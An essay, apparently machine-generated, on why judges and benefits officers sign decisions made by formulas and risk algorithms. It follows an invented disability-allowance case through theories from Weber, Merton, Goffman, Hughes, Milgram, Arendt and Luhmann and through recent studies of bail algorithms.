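# Why professionals put their names to automated decisions in courts and public administration

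## Officials who answer for decisions a system has made

Courts, welfare offices and child protection agencies settle many cases with the help of formulas and computer systems. Some are tables that turn a few facts into a number, and others are statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime or stay out of work. A professional usually still signs the outcome, even when the formula has left little to decide. A judge passes the sentence, a caseworker refuses the payment, or an assessor approves the care plan. Why they agree to sign is a question for sociology as much as for law.

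In an invented case, a benefits officer named Ruth interviews Daniel, who has applied for a disability allowance. She spends forty minutes asking him how far he can walk, whether he can cook a meal and who helps him dress. For each question, she picks the answer on her screen that is closest to what he tells her. The program adds up the points and returns a total of 11. He needs at least 12 to qualify. Ruth thinks Daniel needs the money, but she signs the letter of refusal.

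The refusal is an *automated decision*, a result that a fixed formula or computer system produces from a person's case. The term covers a points table on paper as well as a machine-learning model. *Discretion* is an official's recognised freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. An official *overrides* the system by replacing its result with another. If Ruth is officially responsible for the refusal but has little practical power to change it, she is a *nominal decision-maker*.

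*Legitimacy* means the belief of those subject to an authority that it has the right to decide, so Daniel's view counts here, not Ruth's. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), while many philosophers keep it for authority that is in fact justified. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stronger condition than their believing that it is legitimate. Suppose Daniel accepts the refusal because he thinks Ruth weighed his case. That is enough for legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it may not be in Beetham's, because Daniel also believes that somebody ought to have weighed his case, and nobody did. *Legitimation* is what an institution does to create or keep the belief that it has the right to decide,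 such as printing an officer's name at the foot of a letter.

*Complicity* means knowingly contributing to a wrong that others direct or commit. Ruth is not complicit if the points table is fair, or if she has no way of telling that it is unfair, however uncomfortable she felt when she signed.

### How far the role is nominal

Three questions help classify a role like Ruth's: whether she is allowed to change the result, whether she has the time and information to judge it, and whether she answers for it if it turns out wrong.

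In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a process "quasi-automated" when people merely rubber-stamp the output of an otherwise automatic system. He considers seven factors: the operator's time, qualifications, liability, support, access to information, authority, and how far she must adapt to the system. He thinks she should regularly change results, not just have permission to, and that if she hardly ever disagrees with the machine, her agency is probably insufficient. That last inference is shaky, because overrides will be rare both when the operator rubber-stamps results and when she carefully checks an accurate system. To tell the two apart, one would need a set of cases in which the system was known to be wrong, and a count of how many the operator caught.

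The tests often produce different results for the same person. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk who has to turn away a driver whose insurance card is on a phone, because the licensing office demands paper. The clerk understands the problem but has no authority to fix it, and nobody is likely to blame her. Police officers at a border are in nearly the opposite position. Wagner describes systems that pick out travellers from passenger records and social media data. In theory, officers may ignore their suggestions. But he cites an estimate from the EU border agency Frontex that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead. He bases this view on conversations with people who know the work, not on counts. The officers are nonetheless personally liable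 for mistakes, while the software's developers are not.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can fairly bear responsibility when she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who consults advisory software may well meet that standard. Someone who is liable without meeting it is a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds, on technical grounds, that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways the person could not have prevented, in which case blaming her amounts to scapegoating.

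Ruth's results are mixed. She may be able to change the total only by asking a supervisor. After forty minutes with Daniel, she has far more information about him than the program does, but she has no idea why cooking is worth two points and walking four. An official can know a lot about the person and nothing about the system, or the reverse.

### The institution, the officer and the claimant

The agency's reasons for keeping Ruth, her reasons for accepting the role and Daniel's view of it are separate matters, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

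Crootof and colleagues find nine possible reasons for an agency to involve a person in automated decisions. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, carry the liability, slow things down, preserve a job, or link the public to the system. The person may also serve as a "stand-in", whose presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in such systems currently fill this last role. In some places the law also requires a person's involvement.

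There is some evidence that human reviewers catch mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MIDAS accuse people of benefit fraud with no human involvement, and auditors later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where an employee had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not show how much review helped, and 44% is still a high error rate. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

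Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between having real influence over a case and appearing to have it. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person only seems to decide, after design features that imitate an older device, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. People who mistake the clerk for a decision-maker think they have more chances to change the outcome than they do. Daniel may spend his energy on persuading Ruth when he should be preparing an appeal. This argument is conceptual and does not draw on a survey of claimants. Crootof and colleagues report one empirical study, by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in it, although the source of the data mattered far more. An agency therefore has some reason to present a human decision-maker to the public, whether or not that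 person can change the outcome.

### Six reasons she might accept

None of this explains why Ruth puts her name to the system's decisions. At least six reasons could, and several may apply at once. The list is provisional and does not come from any single theorist. Asking her would help only so far, because people find it easier to tell an interviewer about duty and concern for claimants than about fear for their jobs. It is better to work out what each reason would lead her to do.

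| Possible reason | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the system decides better | She follows it when nobody checks, and departs from it only when she knows something it could not take into account | She stops consulting it as soon as it becomes optional |
| She thinks obedience is the duty of her office | She applies results she believes mistaken, and applies the opposite ones after a lawful change of rule | Her obedience lapses when her supervisor is away |
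| She needs the job | Officers on probation comply more than officers with secure posts | Secure officers comply just as much |
| She keeps parts of the work she values | She gives up the calculation quietly but fights to keep the interview | She goes on signing after the interviews have ended |
| The system shields her from blame | She follows a recommendation more closely than a bare score with the same information in it | She complies just as readily where she alone would take the blame |
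| She thinks staying limits harm | Her claimants fare better than those of colleagues who like the system | Their results are no different |

Bail decisions in Kentucky come close to testing the fifth reason. Before June 2011 the state's judges already had a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or face rearrest. A new policy then added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. A judge who valued the system only for its predictions therefore had no reason to decide differently. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions rose by 30 to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk, even after allowing for judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy obliged them to look. Albright's explanation is that a judge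 who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant reoffends. The result fits that explanation, but the motive is inferred from behaviour, and judges who felt a duty to follow official guidance would have changed their decisions in much the same way. One way to separate the two explanations would be to check whether the effect is larger in cases where a mistake would make the news.

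Judicial elections offer limited evidence about motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. A sense of duty would not vary with the electoral calendar, so it cannot fully explain these judges' behaviour. It is harder to tell whether they wanted to keep their posts or to avoid blame, since blame is how an elected judge loses her post. Ruth does not face voters, so she might well have one motive without the other.

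If Ruth defers because she thinks the system decides better, she may have good grounds. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), an earlier bail study by the same three economists, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Deference would often have been wise, but the study doesn't show that officials believe so, and these judges were overriding the algorithm.

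Officials who are more devoted to public service can be less obedient to their superiors. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of over 1,700 Brazilian federal civil servants under President Michel Temer, who many observers thought had come to power undemocratically. The survey measured "public service motivation", a mix of self-sacrifice, compassion, attraction to public service and commitment to public values. Officials with more of it were more likely to object to policies they thought were against the public interest, to sabotage them and to want to leave. Devotion to the public and obedience to superiors are therefore distinct motives, and a researcher who finds that officials have a strong sense of duty still has to find out to whom they feel it. The survey did not concern automated systems, and a points table gives officials much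 less reason to object than a president caught on tape apparently engaging in bribery.

It also bears on the sixth reason. Schuster and colleagues reason that if the most public-spirited officials leave, those who remain will put up less resistance. An official who stays to limit harm reasons the same way. But the study measured intentions to leave, not what happened to policy afterwards. Officials can easily claim to be limiting harm, so the claim needs support from evidence of what happens to actual claimants.

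The fourth reason applies only if officials still have some discretion to value. *Bureaucratic Silences (2026)*, a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, draws on earlier research to argue that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion instead of eliminating it. In Ruth's office, some of this discretion is now used in filling in the form. Daniel told her that he can make soup if his sister has chopped the vegetables, and Ruth decided that this meant "cooks with difficulty".

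### From endorsement to resignation

An official can accept a system to varying degrees. Ruth might endorse the points table and sign gladly. She might comply reluctantly, perhaps sending her manager a memo about the cooking question. She might quietly evade the table by recording "cannot cook", which brings the total to 12. Or she might reject it altogether and resign, in which case someone else would presumably sign the letter.

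Researchers who study dissent in government have named most of the ways officials respond to decisions they disagree with. O'Leary (2017), in *The New Guerrilla Government*, uses the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' explicit or implied wishes. Schuster and colleagues add sabotage to the economist Albert Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty, and they count simply not carrying out a policy as sabotage. They treat loyalty as whatever remains when an official takes none of the other courses. That category is awkward here because it groups the officer who admires the points table with the one who dislikes it and signs anyway. For *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell interviewed staff of four US federal public lands agencies and divided the responses more finely, by how engaged people were in their work and whether they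 meant to help or to damage. Their categories include neglect, passive helpfulness, and duty with high or low engagement.

Evasion is also hard to see from outside. If Ruth changes an answer, the file shows 12 points and an award, which agrees with the program, so anyone who counts overrides will classify her as compliant.

### The case for limiting discretion

Ruth's extra point helps Daniel, but another claimant with the same kitchen and the same sister may see a stricter officer and leave with 11. Treating like cases alike is the main argument for fixed formulas, and Crootof and colleagues accept that algorithms do this better than people. They warn that if officials adjust every case to its circumstances, they lose the gains in fairness and efficiency, and also lose a good system's accuracy whenever they introduce an error.

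Discretion can also favour some groups unintentionally. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, point out that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so an office that grants exceptions on request can end up favouring men. Schuster and colleagues also raise a democratic objection against the officials they studied. An official who calls a policy unprincipled may only disagree with it, and an elected government is entitled to rank values differently from its staff.

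Alkhatib and Bernstein argue, however, that human officials have an advantage in cases the rule-makers never imagined, because they can rethink what the rule is for before deciding. A system can at best adjust after the decision, and often only after somebody has shown the decision to be wrong. The value of this advantage depends on how many unusual cases there are and who judges them. In the 2023 bail study, 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges used relevant private information more and reacted less to dramatic events. Banning overrides would have made this group's decisions worse, though it would have improved those of most of their colleagues.

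## Theories of duty, dirty work and obedience, 1919 to 1963

An officer who may not override a system, or who rarely should, still has to sign results she disagrees with. Officials were signing decisions they disagreed with long before computers, and between 1919 and 1963 several sociologists, a psychologist and a political philosopher tried to explain why. None of them was writing about automated decisions. Some of their theories address why the officer accepts the role, and others address why the institution wants her in it.

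### The official's honour

In *Politics as Vocation*, Weber (1919) distinguished three grounds on which people accept a ruler's right to command: long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of rules and in the powers those rules give to an office. The last is legal authority, which modern civil servants both exercise and are subject to. Daniel can accept Ruth's refusal if he believes the law entitles her office to refuse him, whatever he thinks of her.

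Weber expects the official to administer impartially and leave the fighting to politicians. The official may object to an order that seems wrong to him, but if his superiors insist, his honour lies in carrying it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber praises this as moral discipline and self-denial in the highest sense, and he thinks the whole apparatus of the state would fall to pieces without it.

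Weber held that a political leader has an exclusive personal responsibility for what he does, which he cannot reject or pass on. He thought officials made poor leaders because they had learned the opposite habit, and he blamed Germany's old regime for putting such men in charge. His defence of obedience therefore covers Ruth only if someone above her answers for the points table. If a contractor chose the weights and the minister has never looked at them, Ruth may have the self-denial that Weber admired, but nobody is taking the responsibility that was supposed to justify it. It is also unclear what counts as a superior insisting on an order. If Ruth sends a memo about the cooking question and her manager replies that the program comes from head office, she has objected, but no one has considered her objection.

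Weber is the main source for the idea that Ruth signs because obedience is the duty of her office. But in the same lecture he says that rulers also hold their staff through pay and social honour, and he calls the fear of losing these the "final and decisive basis" of the staff's solidarity with the ruler. That supports the view that she signs because she needs the job. Weber gives no evidence about which motive is usually stronger, and his passage on the official's honour sets a standard rather than describing how officials behave. We should be careful about assuming they meet it, since the more public-spirited of the Brazilian civil servants surveyed by Schuster and colleagues were more willing to resist.

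### When the rule becomes the purpose

Weber described an official who has convictions of his own but sets them aside. Merton (1957), in an essay first published in 1940, explained how an official might stop having such convictions.

A bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it encourages its staff to feel strongly about discipline. To be safe, it encourages more of this feeling than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The feeling then shifts from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves, which Merton calls the displacement of goals. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the official applies the rule anyway, and the devotion that generally makes the office efficient gets in the way. She seldom notices, because the rule has come to matter to her in itself.

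Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag to a region that Americans had explored and occupied. The case is less one-sided than Merton makes it sound, because the bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would settle an international question on which it had no authority. An official who remembered the purpose of the residence rule might have given the same explanation.

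Merton thought careers strengthen the attachment. Promotion by seniority, pensions and rising salaries reward the methodical official, who gradually fits her thoughts and feelings to the career ahead of her. This complicates the test for whether officers comply because they need the job. Merton thought the attachment forms in long, secure careers, so he would expect officers in secure posts to comply readily too.

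Merton's official and Weber's behave alike until the rules change. Weber's would apply a new points table on the morning it came into force, but Merton's would be slow to adopt it, because officials take pride in their established routines and resent changes that others impose on them. On Merton's account, Ruth's colleagues might well have fought the program when it arrived and might defend it just as stubbornly ten years later. Neither reaction would be good evidence of whether they object to automation or think it works.

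Merton gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how many officials end up like this. Ruth apparently has not, since she thinks Daniel needs the money.

He also expected conflict between officials and claimants, because claimants tend to believe that their problems are special, while officials have to fit them into categories. Unemployed men at the Greenwich Employment Exchange, for example, complained that the clerks were abrupt and superior. Unlike a shop's customers, claimants usually have nowhere else to go.

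### Consoling the person who loses

An office in this position has to deal with the people it disappoints. Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, based his account of how it does this on confidence tricksters.

In the swindle he describes, one of the team befriends a victim, known as the mark, and offers him a share in a bet that the team has supposedly rigged in his favour. The mark wins a little, stakes more, and loses everything through an apparent accident. The team then leaves with his money. Most marks go home quietly, but a few want to call the police, which would harm the team's business. So one of the swindlers, called the cooler, sometimes stays behind to calm the mark by describing what has happened in a way that the mark can accept.

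The mark has lost his money and also his belief that he was too shrewd to be taken in. Goffman can therefore extend the theory beyond crime to rejected suitors, failed students and employees passed over for promotion. Each has claimed in front of other people to be a certain kind of person, and events have contradicted the claim, even if nobody deceived them. Some losses, such as a bereavement, cast no doubt on the loser. The people hardest to console are those whose loss seems to prove them unfit for what they claimed to be, because they then look like frauds as well as failures. Daniel has suffered this kind of loss. He came to the interview as a disabled man asking for what the law owed him, and his 11 points make him officially less disabled than he said he was.

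An organisation may choose as its cooler someone senior, whose words carry more weight and who can better stand being hated, or it may choose a friend or an equal. Doctors and priests console the dying, and a restaurant uses its hostess. Goffman notes that people in high office still dislike being hated, and often try to present themselves as "merely the agents of the deed". A points table makes this easy, because Ruth can truthfully tell Daniel that the program did not give him enough points.

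Goffman then lists ways to console the mark. The cooler can offer a lesser status in place of the lost one, as when a medical student switches to dentistry. He can offer another attempt, which people are often offered but seldom take. He can let the mark shout until his anger runs out. He can stall, so that the mark has time to get used to the loss before he is certain of it. Or he can offer the mark compensation, or the appearance of having chosen to go, in return for leaving quietly. Ruth might do several of these things in the last five minutes of an interview, by mentioning a smaller grant, explaining how to ask for a second look, and listening while Daniel complains about the form. None of this is dishonest, and a kind officer would probably do all of it.

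Sometimes consolation fails. The mark may break down, turn violent against himself or others, or complain formally to someone who has to take notice. Goffman adds that associations defending a minority's rights may encourage him, because a test case can be more useful to them than a pacified member. He may also "turn sour", outwardly accepting the loss but withdrawing all goodwill. Or he may set up on his own, like a politician who loses in his party and founds another. To avoid these outcomes, organisations try to discourage unsuitable applicants early, or put up with people who have already failed.

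Goffman's theory is an early explanation of why an institution would have a person present a bad result. Swindlers can leave town, but an institution stays where it is and has to pacify the people it lets down. The theory applies whether or not the person presenting the result had any say in it, since the cooler does not need the power to give the money back. Protecting the dignity of those affected, one of the purposes that Crootof and colleagues listed, is similar, but Goffman's institution is mainly trying to avoid trouble.

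He supports the theory with well-chosen examples but no measurements. An agency could test it by telling some claimants in person that they had been refused and others by letter, then comparing appeal rates among claimants with equally strong cases. Fewer appeals after a conversation would fit the theory, but they would also fit a more innocent explanation, that officers make the rules clear and people with weak cases see that they will lose. The agency would therefore have to look separately at the claimants who ought to have won.

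Goffman says less about the cooler's motive than about the agency's, but he does describe how coolers live with the job. Those in service organisations tell themselves that the customer did not really need what he asked for, and that complaints are a sign of bad temper rather than injury. If he is right, Ruth's opinion of the points table is weaker evidence than it looks. An officer who has refused hundreds of people has a reason to conclude that most of them were exaggerating, and her belief that the system decides well may be a result of signing rather than the cause of it. But Goffman thinks that most people cannot stay insensitive to suffering when somebody confronts them with it, so he calls cooling a kind of "dirty work". Later sociologists would call part of the effort emotional labour.

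### Work that others would rather not see

Goffman credited his approach to Everett Hughes, a sociologist at Chicago who liked to compare occupations that people normally keep apart. Schneewind (2024), in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, explains that this approach assumes a pattern found in one kind of work, even an odd one, will turn up in others in some form, so a researcher can learn about doctors by studying plumbers. This assumption is also the only justification for comparing a benefits officer with a swindler. Schneewind treats the resulting concepts as hypotheses, which seems right, because a resemblance between two jobs can guide research on the second but doesn't prove anything about it.

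Hughes's essay on the Nazi atrocities, *Good People and Dirty Work* (1962), began as a lecture he gave soon after a long visit to West Germany in 1948. In its central conversation, as retold by the New Statesman (2021), an architect told Hughes that he was ashamed of the atrocities, and then added that there had been a Jewish "problem" which had to be settled somehow. Hughes concluded that respectable people can disown an act and still want its result.

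According to an interview in Center for Justice Innovation's *The Question of Dirty Work*, Hughes saw the killers as agents of the "good people", who had given them an "unconscious mandate", rather than as a rogue operation. He thought that every society delegates unpleasant tasks in this way, usually on a much smaller scale, and then avoids looking while somebody does them.

People who accept dirty work tend to lose standing by it. Press (2021), a journalist who has applied the idea to present-day America, writes that the public judges them harshly when it notices them at all, and that this hides everyone else's part in the work. In an interview with Liu, *How America Learned to Outsource Its Dirtiest Work to the Least Powerful*, he includes prison psychiatrists and drone operators among his cases and says that the work harms them as well as others. Ashforth, in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*,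 defines dirty work by its stigma, which may be physical (garbage, death), social (dealing with stigmatised clients) or moral (deceiving or confronting people). Ruth's work carries social stigma and some moral stigma. Ashforth adds that dirty work tends to fall to people who are already marginal, and that doing it stigmatises them further.

If the people who accept dirty work are those with few alternatives, the theory supports the view that officers sign because they need the job. Davis (1984), in *Good People Doing Dirty Work*, finds a less generous implication in the original essay, that people who do dirty work may be defective in some way. Neither account fits a judge, who has plenty of alternatives and considerable prestige.

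Two other concepts, licence and mandate, fit judges better. According to Schneewind, in *Social Authority (License and Mandate)*, an occupation has *licence* when it has won something like a monopoly over an area of life and its members may tell others what to do there, whatever their rank. It has a *mandate* when it can also tell others how to think about that area. Hughes (1958), in *Licence and Mandate*, describes how mandates vary in scope. At the least, other people give the workers room. A modern doctor's mandate extends to the working conditions of nurses and technicians. The clergy of a strictly Catholic country may claim the right to control what a whole population believes on nearly every important question.

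A points table can separate an occupation's licence from its mandate. Ruth keeps her licence to ask a stranger how he washes, and he has to answer if he wants the money. But the people who wrote the table now hold the mandate to say what counts as being disabled. A judge could likewise still pass sentence but no longer decide what a crime deserves. An occupation that has lost its mandate has more reason to guard its licence, which supports the idea that officers accept a nominal role to keep the parts of the work they value.

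The idea of an unconscious mandate is much harder to test, because if people neither admit nor know that they wanted something, it is difficult to say what would show that they didn't. One could tell voters in detail how an agency refuses claims and see whether they still supported it. If they were appalled and made the agency stop, they had probably given it no such mandate. Whatever the result, the moral weight of the theory's first example should not carry over to other cases. Ruth's agency may be refusing exactly the people it should, and others could still be glad not to do her work themselves.

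### Orders in a laboratory

Hughes had argued from conversations, while the psychologist Stanley Milgram set up an experiment at Yale. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for a supposed study of memory. Each man played the teacher. The learner, an accomplice of Milgram's, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of thirty switches, which were marked from 15 to 450 volts but gave the learner no real shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and he soon stopped answering. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter went through four set prompts, ending by telling him that he had no other choice and must go on.

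Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled or laughed nervously as they did so.

In one of the many variations that Milgram collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), another person pressed the switches while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. This variation is the closest to Ruth's position, because she asks the questions while something else delivers the result. But she also signs the letter, and no participant had to sign anything. In another variation, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about one in five participants obeyed fully, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Ruth would do much the same if she recorded "cannot cook".

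Milgram explained obedience by the *agentic state*, in which a person stops seeing himself as acting for his own purposes and sees himself as carrying out someone else's. He feels responsible to the authority for doing the task well, but no longer feels responsible for its effects. This supports the idea that officers comply because the blame falls on the system, though Milgram's participant feels less guilty, while the judges in the Kentucky bail study may only have wanted to look less guilty. It supports Weber's sense of duty less than one might expect, because a man who considered obedience his duty would have kept obeying after the experimenter left the room.

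The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram misread his own results. On their account, participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed that helping science was worth the distress, not because they had handed over their judgement. Their evidence includes Jerry Burger's partial repeat of the experiment in 2009, in which nobody continued after hearing the experimenter's last prompt, the one most like a plain order. This evidence is limited, because only the most reluctant participants reached that prompt. To avoid this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) ran an online study that gave each group a single prompt. Again the order worked worst, and the appeal to science worked best. However, their participants only had to apply unpleasant words to groups of people, which is much milder than giving what they believed were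 450-volt shocks, as Milgram's participants did.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, officers sign because they believe in what the agency is doing. This is close to the view that Ruth thinks the system decides better, but she could believe in the agency's purpose and still doubt its calculations. Reminding officers that they are responsible might reduce bad decisions if they obey because they have stopped feeling responsible, but officers who obey because they believe in the work would need evidence that it is going wrong.

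Critics have also objected to how Milgram conducted the experiments. Diana Baumrind argued in 1964 that he had exposed people to severe distress and abused their trust. Gina Perry, who went through the recordings and interviewed participants for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published account suggests. She also found that many participants left without learning that the shocks were fake. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only a little over half of respondents said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain. If the doubters were the ones who carried on, the figure of 26 overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. The comparisons between variations are more reliable than any single figure, provided that participants were about equally suspicious in each.

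A session lasted about an hour, whereas Ruth has been signing letters for years. The participants had no job at stake, and the experimenter told them that the money was theirs just for coming. Ruth has more opportunities to resist than they did, because she can sleep on a decision, talk to a colleague or ring a union, and she has had time to find out what happens to the people she refuses. But she also has a pension, a manager and a long habit of signing. It is hard to say whether these differences make her more or less likely to go along overall. The laboratory finding that carries over best is that small changes in the arrangement, such as who presses the switch and who is in the room, greatly changed how many ordinary people went along. The experiments provide almost no evidence about what someone comes to believe about her work after ten years of it.

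### Rule by nobody

Milgram's participants could point to the man giving the orders, but Hannah Arendt thought that in a bureaucracy there is often no such man. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and added that it is still a form of rule and can be among the cruellest. Each official applies decisions made by another office, so the person affected can't find anyone who decided the matter and has nobody to argue with or hold to account.

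Arendt's claim is about who takes responsibility, and it leaves open what the official feels. It contradicts Weber's account of how the arrangement should work, in which the official gives up responsibility so that a leader can take it on. In the system Arendt describes, the officials give it up and nobody takes it on. If Ruth's manager, the contractor and the minister each say that the weights were someone else's responsibility, Daniel is living under rule by nobody.

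She did not think this excused the officials. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book on the trial of an organiser of the Holocaust, rejects the defence that he was only a cog. In a postscript she argued that a court turns cogs back into human beings, because it tries persons and not systems. She also thought "obedience" was the wrong word for what adults do in politics, where to obey is to support. If she is right, Weber's official cannot carry out an order without endorsing it, as he hoped to do. Her argument is less damning in Ruth's case, since a points table may well deserve her support.

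"Nobody" can also be an exaggeration. Somebody proposed a threshold of 12, somebody else agreed, and a patient investigator might find the minutes. But Daniel has a month to appeal and no access to the files, so for him the difference is slight. Ruth's position is little better. The system may seem to shield her from blame as long as everyone treats the result as the program's, but if a court or an inquiry asks who refused Daniel, it will find her name first.

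## Theories of professionals in large organisations, 1966 to 1995

Investigators who find Ruth's name on the refusal may not learn much from her, because she can describe her forty minutes with Daniel but can't explain why his answers came to 11. Between 1966 and 1995, several writers on administration, law and work studied organisations where this kind of gap between responsibility and knowledge was normal. Luhmann, Meyer and Rowan, and Porter mainly asked what an organisation gains from its procedures, official roles and calculations. Cover, Lipsky, Hochschild and Derber asked how the people inside it live with results they did not choose. Only Luhmann studied the computerised office.

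### Responsibility in an automated office

By 1966, West German offices were using computers to calculate salaries and pensions, and some lawyers doubted that a machine could apply rules that the law addresses to people. Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist and former civil servant, described the usual procedure in a lecture that year, included in his *Reform und Beratung* (2020). A clerk put the facts into machine-readable form, the machine did the calculation, and the office sent out the notice, if possible without another check. Luhmann expected another arrangement to become more common, in which the program stopped at an unusual case, or at a point that called for discretion, and printed it out for a clerk to settle.

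Luhmann saw no objection in principle to automating administrative decisions. He argued that administration already "neutralises the person as a decision factor". The result is supposed to follow from general rules that anyone can check, so it shouldn't matter which official applies them. Automation takes this idea further, because a computer has no convictions to set aside, as Weber's official did.

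He admitted that offices would lose intuition, tact, the experience that builds up only in individuals, and the authority of a persuasive person. He thought these losses were serious but mainly transitional. One of his own examples makes that doubtful. Staff in the pension insurance offices could already no longer do the calculations without the machines, which he called worrying. Staff who can't do a calculation will struggle to notice when the machine gets it wrong, even after everyone is used to the machine.

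In his book *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (1966), Luhmann argued that automation makes daily decisions simpler by making the whole system more complicated. The difficult judgements move from the officer to the people who design the system. Ruth does not have to decide how much cooking matters compared with walking, because somebody decided that before she met Daniel.

Responsibility does not shift so neatly. In an earlier book on formal organisation, from 1964, Luhmann had distinguished taking on uncertainty from being accountable, which people usually treat as the same thing. Somebody takes on uncertainty by turning doubtful information into a firm statement that others rely on. Being accountable means answering for mistakes. Ruth takes on some uncertainty when she decides that Daniel "cooks with difficulty". The designers took on far more when they set the weights,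 but only Ruth signs the letter.

Luhmann's lecture gives an example from public finance, where one official traditionally ordered a payment and another made it, so that each checked the other. A computer could do both jobs more cheaply. Luhmann thought that nobody at any single point could then answer fully for the whole system, and that safety would have to come from its design, for instance from sealing the machines against tampering. In *Algorithmic accountability als Lösung*, Hofmann uses Luhmann's later work to add that the decisions of a strictly rule-based program have always already been made by whoever fixed the rule. Daniel's claim may therefore have been lost years before he applied.

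Offices may have automated without ever properly deciding to. Luhmann feared this would happen, and compared automation to road deaths, which he put at 12,000 to 14,000 a year. He argued that no chancellor would agree to execute that many people at random so that everyone else could drive, but the country put up with the deaths because nobody ever had to decide on them.

His evidence was a survey of practice in German offices, which he called rough and possibly out of date, and the rest of his case is argument. If he is right, an officer who presents a system's decisions to the public should be able to defend the data she entered but not the result. One could test this by giving officers their own finished cases and asking them to explain the totals. If most of them can, less of the judgement has moved to the system's designers than he thought.

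### Taking part in a procedure

In *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("legitimation through procedure", 1969), Luhmann asked how courts get people to accept judgments that go against them. He defined legitimacy as a general readiness to accept decisions, within limits, before knowing what they will be. This requires less of Daniel than Weber's definition does, since he might be ready to accept a refusal without believing that anyone had the right to refuse him.

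At the start of the process, nobody knows the outcome, so each side has a reason to take part. Taking part means accepting a role, such as claimant or witness, and keeping to its rules. People make statements that they can't easily take back, and the dispute gradually shrinks to a few specific points. By the end, the loser has helped to build the record used to decide against him, and his grievance has become so particular that other people don't see it as theirs. He may still be furious, but Luhmann's point is that he will find few allies, so he has to adjust.

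Daniel's interview fits this description fairly well. He answered every question himself and volunteered the detail about the soup. If he asks why he got 11 points, the agency can show him his own answers. Goffman's cooler starts work after the loss, whereas the interview prepared Daniel for it beforehand. This works even if Ruth has no power over the total, as long as Daniel does not know what it will be. Luhmann, though, was thinking mainly of courts, elections and parliaments. He was more doubtful that administrative offices should take on this task, because people who dislike an office's decision can take it to court.

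He did not measure whether participation has this effect. The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) came closer with an experiment in which they set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters fixed the target, some only after they had announced it, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time. So people seem to value being heard even when it has no influence. But students lose little by missing a target in a laboratory, and people can appeal even when they think a procedure fair.

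Early critics noticed how little evidence Luhmann offered. Münstermann, in *Zur Rechtstheorie Niklas Luhmanns*, accused him of presenting speculation to judges and senior officials as though research had established it. Münstermann also distinguished calculating a pension by computer, where one can list every relevant fact in advance, from applying legal rules, which contain vague terms. A judge has to interpret these terms, estimate consequences and draw on experience. The judge then writes up the result as if it followed by strict logic, and the verdict is easier to accept because the judge seems to have had no alternative. Ruth's points table combines the two, because adding the points is strict logic but "with difficulty" is a vague term.

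If the agency had claimants fill in the form online instead of interviewing them, but kept Ruth's signature on the letters, then on Luhmann's account complaints and appeals should rise, even if the same people were refused. If they didn't rise, the interviews had not been preventing complaints and appeals.

### A role that outsiders expect

Like Daniel, courts, auditors, ministers and journalists might want to see an officer involved. Most of them expect a properly run agency to have qualified staff who check things.

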